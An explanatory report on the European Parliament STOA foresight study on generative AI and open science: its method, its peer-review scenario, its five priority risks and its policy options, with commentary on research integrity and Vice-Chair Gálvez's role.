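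The keynote speaker, Maura Hiney of University College Dublin, had set out her views in the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Dr Maura Hiney on the future of research integrity* (2026). She warned of invented data and references, and of systems whose reasoning even their makers can't follow. Like Contera, she put much of the blame on rewards for quantity. Her preferred reform was to judge researchers on the quality of their work, which takes assessors a lot of time. AI could save some of that time, but Hiney pointed out that different AI models give different assessments of the same work, and that researchers might start writing to score well with the software, which would replace one bad metric with another. She recommended human oversight, disclosure of AI use and training for editors and reviewers.

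The publishers' association STM reported in *EU Parliament event on research integrity highlights collective responsibility* that several speakers wanted to address the motives for misconduct before punishing it. An audience member asked whether so much talk of misconduct might help people who are hostile to research. Gálvez was scheduled to give the closing remarks, but neither STM nor the Parliament's research service reported what she said.

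### Gálvez on scientific advice

Direct quotations from Gálvez on scientific advice are hard to find. When the Panel elected its Bureau in October 2024, the European Science-Media Hub quoted Ehler, who called scientific advice more important than ever because the EU was regulating several transitions at once. It also quoted Negrescu on STOA's role in policymaking, but not Gálvez. The agenda on her website lists her part in the Japan conference but includes no statement. The closest thing to her own words is a note-taker's record, in Spanish, of the two questions she asked there.

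The events Gálvez opened suggest that she wants technology policy to draw on social research as well as engineering, which would fit her career as an economic historian. This is only an inference, because a Vice-Chair also opens events that colleagues proposed, and staff write the descriptions.

No statement by Gálvez as Vice-Chair about severe AI risks or loss of human control has come to light.

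## The foresight study on generative AI and open science

The study that Gálvez announced in April 2025 has since been published as *Open science and the effects of generative artificial intelligence in scientific exchange*. The title follows her announcement almost word for word, so STOA had probably settled the subject before she spoke. Julia Priess-Buchheit coordinated the study, wrote it with eleven others, and planned to publish it in August 2026, a month after presenting it to the Panel.

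Gálvez had described the study as a complement to the Commission's promotion of AI in science. Priess-Buchheit similarly told the European Science-Media Hub that scientists already use AI, so the important question is whether it strengthens or undermines reliable research and public trust. She uses "scientific exchange" to mean the movement of knowledge between researchers, policymakers and society.

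Universo Abierto, a library blog at the University of Salamanca, summarised the finished study in *Ciencia abierta e inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026). The summary is useful but needs some caution. Its link to the study carries a ChatGPT tag, so the blogger probably got the link from a chatbot and may have drafted the text with one. The blog also attributes the study's proposals to the European Parliament, but they are the authors' own.

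### The plan and how it changed

The study's protocol, *Open Science and the Effects of Generative AI in Scientific Exchange*, sets out five research questions:

1. What is the present state of knowledge, regulation and practice?
2. What opportunities, challenges and trends are emerging?
3. What futures do the people and organisations involved foresee?
4. Which risks and safeguards should MEPs consider, especially those on the industry, internal market and culture committees?
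5. Which policy options best balance innovation, transparency and research integrity?

Unlike the others, the fifth question needs a value judgement. Someone who cares most about fast discovery will weigh speed against care differently from someone who cares most about careful research, and reviewing documents can't show which of them is right.

The researchers planned to start with documents from 2019 to 2025, including EU policies and transcripts of STOA workshops. Five to eight participants would then spend a full day building scenarios together and assessing them. From this, the researchers would draw up a risk register (an organised list of risks) and a set of policy options with the arguments for and against each.

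The foresight study sorts the effects of AI with STEEPED, a checklist whose letters stand for social, technological, economic, environmental, political/legal, ethical and demographic. The *STOA Workshop Summary* uses it to analyse the April 2025 workshop. Under "social" it lists faster publication, which leaves less time for criticism, and the tendency of researchers to read AI summaries instead of dealing directly with colleagues. "Environmental" covers the energy that computing uses. "Demographic" here has the unusual meaning of inequalities between regions, disciplines and career stages.

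A checklist like this makes it harder to overlook a whole category, such as energy use in a discussion of peer review. But it doesn't show which effects matter most, and many effects fit several categories. A university that can't afford a good AI model, for example, has an economic problem, a technological one and, by the study's definition, a demographic one.

The protocol describes scenarios that a handful of participants would create together, but a larger group of experts wrote them, as Priess Buchheit, Marušić and colleagues explain in their *Horizon Scenario Collection*. The contributors included researchers, policy advisers, ethics specialists, funders, journalists, and people from publishing and research infrastructure. *AI and Open Science*, an article by Priess-Buchheit and Wilder (2026) for the European University Association, describes the final method as literature synthesis,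 scenarios and expert deliberation.

The more important change is that the twelve people who contributed scenarios are also the study's twelve authors. They therefore supplied the answer to the third research question, which is how stakeholders imagine the future. Priess-Buchheit had invited experts for their earlier work in the field and could not reimburse their time or travel. This probably favoured people who already believed in open science and whose employers would let them spend time on the study.

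### Peer review in the mid-2030s

The scenarios range from better collaboration to fragmentation, inequality and a crisis of knowledge. The first, on quality control in research, is one of the hopeful ones. In it, public funders have abandoned traditional peer review, which was slow, opaque and unable to cope with research done with AI. They have replaced it with a shared public system that doesn't depend on journals.

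In this future, a researcher deposits an open research package instead of submitting a paper. The package contains her data, code, a description of her methods and a written interpretation that she has edited, possibly from an AI draft. Anyone can read it immediately, before a reviewer has seen it.

Certified AI systems then carry out the first check. They test the statistics, look for inconsistencies in the method, assess the documentation, examine whether others could reproduce the result, and compare the work with the open literature. They produce a public diagnostic report but don't accept or reject the work.

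Next, human reviewers read both the package and the AI report, concentrating on interpretation, ethics and the work's value to society. They come from open pools that research communities maintain. They usually sign their reviews, which are public and count as scholarly work.

The process has no final verdict. Authors correct and update their packages, and reviewers can reassess part of the work without starting again. Readers come to trust a result because they can follow its history, and much less because of the journal's prestige.

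This scenario is attractive, and it addresses a real problem that Contera raised at the April 2025 workshop, the shortage of reviewers' time. It would also reverse the Commission's current advice on peer review. The scenario proposes certification but leaves open who would certify the systems, how often, and what would happen to earlier reports if someone found a fault in a certified model.

The division of labour is harder to defend. Priess-Buchheit wants researchers to keep their methodological judgement, yet in the scenario AI makes the first assessment of methods and statistics. Reviewers who start from that assessment may stop forming their own, particularly when they are short of time, and younger reviewers may never learn how. Having reviewers inspect the package before they see the AI report would reduce this problem but save less time.

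Signed reviews make reviewers accountable, but a doctoral student may hesitate to criticise a professor who could later sit on a hiring committee. Continuous review suits researchers better than doctors or regulators, who at some point have to decide whether a finding is solid enough to act on.

### Five risks

Priess-Buchheit told the European Science-Media Hub that the study identifies five priority risks, and she named unequal access as one of them. Universo Abierto describes four other dangers. They are probably the rest of the five, though the blog doesn't label them that way:

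- **Unequal access.** Some researchers lack the computing power, skills and support to check and reuse other people's work. If the best AI tools are expensive, the distance between rich and poor institutions may grow.
- **Lost provenance.** Provenance is the record of where information came from and what happened to it on the way. When an AI system combines many papers into one answer, a reader may be unable to tell which statements come from original research, which ones the system altered, and whether the references exist.
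- **Synthetic overload.** AI makes it easy to produce papers and summaries in larger numbers than reviewers, editors and readers can check. The scientific literature could grow without getting any better.
- **Dependence on opaque systems.** Research may come to rely on commercial models and platforms that scientists can't inspect and public institutions don't control.
- **Weaker reproducibility.** Other researchers can't retrace an analysis unless its authors record which AI tools they used and how. Even then, a company may have changed or withdrawn the model.

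The risks reinforce each other. For example, overload leaves less time to trace sources, and dependence on a few companies makes access more unequal if they raise prices.

Overload also arises because each researcher who writes faster with AI benefits personally, while everyone shares the extra work of checking. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Catellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) refers in its subtitle to these "individual benefits" and "collective risks". It drew on published research and an academic roundtable in Italy, and found that researchers still disagreed about generative AI. Advice to individual researchers is unlikely to solve the problem of overload. Funders and universities would have to change the rewards for quantity that Contera and Hiney criticised.

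*Open Science at the generative AI turn*, an exploratory analysis of the same subject, gives a general reason to worry about dependence. Open science needs tools for collaborating and sharing results, so the paper treats the character of those tools as directly affecting open science's aims. A team can publish all its data and code and still have done a crucial step with a model that only one company can examine.

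### Why open access is not enough

Priess-Buchheit considers unequal access the biggest gap in European scientific exchange. She argues that a free paper helps only those who can use it. Removing the paywall lets readers find the paper, but they still have to understand the language, judge the method and, ideally, rerun the analysis or build on it.

Generative AI helps with some of these steps by translating, summarising and searching. But a reader still needs the skill to notice when a summary is wrong. She argued that exchange becomes "faster but less equal" if skills and reliable systems remain concentrated in a few places. Her aim is "open capacity", which includes training, trustworthy infrastructure, support in several languages, and verification tools.

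A separate report that the Commission published in October 2026 supports the first half of this argument. It examined case studies of open science infrastructure and open peer review and, according to the European Commission's *Open Science and Equity* (2026), concluded that openness alone cannot ensure fairness. The Brussels Times' *Open Science may deepen divides without deliberate design, EU report warns* (2026) says that the design and governance of a service affect who can use it and contribute to it. Platforms that research communities run themselves can suit researchers' needs better, but often struggle to get long-term funding. The reviewer pools in the STOA scenario could easily have the same problem.

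The second half, that AI will make the inequality worse, is less certain. Belongie expected small teams with little money to gain from AI, and a cheap chatbot may help a researcher who struggles with English more than a native speaker at a rich university. AI could reduce inequality in these ways while increasing it in others. Finding out which effect is larger would require data on what researchers at different institutions publish, reuse and check before and after they adopt AI, which scenarios can't provide.

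### Policy options and their drawbacks

The broadest proposal is to treat scientific exchange as infrastructure that serves the public interest. Governments would then have a reason to pay for its upkeep and to keep publishers and technology companies from controlling it alone. The blog Universo Abierto lists five areas for action: researchers' skills, transparency about the origin of content, reproducibility, inclusion, and Europe's own technological capacity. Under its plan, the study was to give the pros and cons of each option, but the blog leaves them out.

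Provenance is the most developed of these ideas. Priess-Buchheit and Wilder mention shared systems for recording provenance and disclosing the use of AI, and standards set by research communities for documenting model versions and the effect of prompts. Good records would let a reader trace a claim to its source and find where an error entered, but they would take time to keep, and a dishonest author could leave things out. Documentation gives others something to inspect, though Priess-Buchheit and Wilder acknowledge that it doesn't prove a result is reproducible.

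The scenario collection shows how difficult it is to disclose the use of AI. Priess Buchheit and colleagues wrote that generative AI was already part of so many of their working processes that they would not count individual tools. They used small logos to show how each scenario was written, and all the co-authors proofread the text. That is a reasonable compromise for a set of imagined futures, but it falls well short of recording model versions and prompts. If twelve specialists in the subject found a full record impractical, a general duty to keep one would probably lead to a lot of careless form-filling. A duty to record the use of AI only in the steps on which a result depends seems more realistic.

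Building European technological capacity would reduce dependence on foreign companies and give public institutions more control over research data. It would also be expensive, and scientists might end up with weaker tools than their competitors have, in which case they would probably keep using commercial ones. A cheaper alternative is to require that publicly funded researchers can move their data and records between providers, though this would not let them see inside the models.

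Training is the least controversial option, so it is easy to recommend without funding it. Priess-Buchheit and Wilder rightly point out that universities can't demand openness and competence with AI while leaving the time and cost to individual researchers. They want skills to be a requirement across the whole research system. The courses would need frequent revision because advice on spotting AI errors dates quickly.

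Priess-Buchheit and Wilder also propose using AI to help assess researchers. A portfolio could link a dataset to the people who reused it, and show software and replication work that a publication list leaves out. AI would organise the evidence and people would judge it. This could reward useful work that now goes unnoticed, but the portfolio might become another score, as Hiney feared AI assessments generally would. Priess-Buchheit and Wilder therefore want universities to begin with pilots that protect confidential material, test for bias across disciplines and languages, and let researchers challenge mistakes. The pilots should also examine the environmental impact and whether the assessments improve.

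Priess-Buchheit argued that if the EU removed its rules, "several actors would effectively make rules themselves". Publishers and AI companies already set conditions for using their services, so the choice is partly about who makes the rules. That doesn't show that any particular EU rule is good, and a bad EU rule affects everyone, not just one publisher's journals.

### Preparedness and evidence

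The protocol describes the study as exploratory. The study tests no hypotheses, and its analysis is descriptive and expert-led. Such a study can show how something might go wrong and which decisions would then matter, but not how likely that is. The five risks labelled "priorities" reflect the judgement of the twelve experts who chose them, and a group with more AI developers or more sceptics of open science might have chosen differently.

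Priess-Buchheit called the study "a report for parliamentary preparedness, not a single-path forecast". That is a fair reply to the complaint that the scenarios may not come true, since preparing for a risk is useful even if it never occurs. But preparedness still depends on choosing the right risks, and a small group of like-minded people can overlook the same one. The study would be stronger if outsiders had ranked the risks separately and the disagreements had been published.

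The documents under review also stop in 2025, and AI has kept improving since. In the peer-review scenario for the mid-2030s, AI checks methods and people still supply the interpretation. That is plausible, but AI could also be doing much of the interpretation by then, and MEPs should prepare for that too.

Purificato, Bili and colleagues (2025) wrote on a similar subject for the Joint Research Centre in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, which accompanied the Commission's strategy for AI in science. They covered AI in research generally, including climate science, health and clean technology, and aimed to help policymakers maximise its benefits for European research and competitiveness. The STOA study deals more narrowly with generative AI and what happens to knowledge as it passes between people.

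The Joint Research Centre and the STOA study both warn of invented data, uneven adoption and the loss of critical thinking, and both recommend transparency and open science. They differ most on reproducibility, which the Centre says AI improves and the STOA study considers at risk. Both can be right, because AI can help a researcher tidy code and document an experiment, which makes the work easier to repeat. It can also carry out part of the analysis in a way that nobody can repeat after the model changes.

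Gálvez's idea of the study as a complement to the Centre's report therefore holds up reasonably well, since STOA gave more attention to provenance, overload and control of infrastructure. But the study adds scenarios and options more than new evidence, so an MEP would need another source to learn how much harm AI was already doing to scientific exchange.

### Human expertise as a safeguard

Priess-Buchheit put human skills at the centre of fact-checking. Researchers should ask whether they could, at least in theory, reconstruct a piece of knowledge themselves. They should be able to judge whether the process that produced it was sound, and they need deep knowledge of their subject to notice mistakes and missing context.

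That safeguard may weaken as AI improves. If a model became better than experts at some type of problem, an expert's disagreement might be only weak evidence that the model was wrong. Reviewers would still have to ask whether an experiment was worth doing and whether its conclusions fit the data.

AI may also produce results faster than experts can check them, even though checking an answer is often quicker than finding it. *When machines do the research* (2026), from the consultancy Pleiade, calls this a "verification gap" and proposes open science and academic libraries as part of the remedy.

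Priess-Buchheit's other safeguard, which she called the best one, is less vulnerable to this problem. She wants researchers to make the whole chain of evidence visible, including the data, methods, tools and assumptions, and to say who is responsible for it. Experts and AI systems can use such a record to find each other's mistakes.
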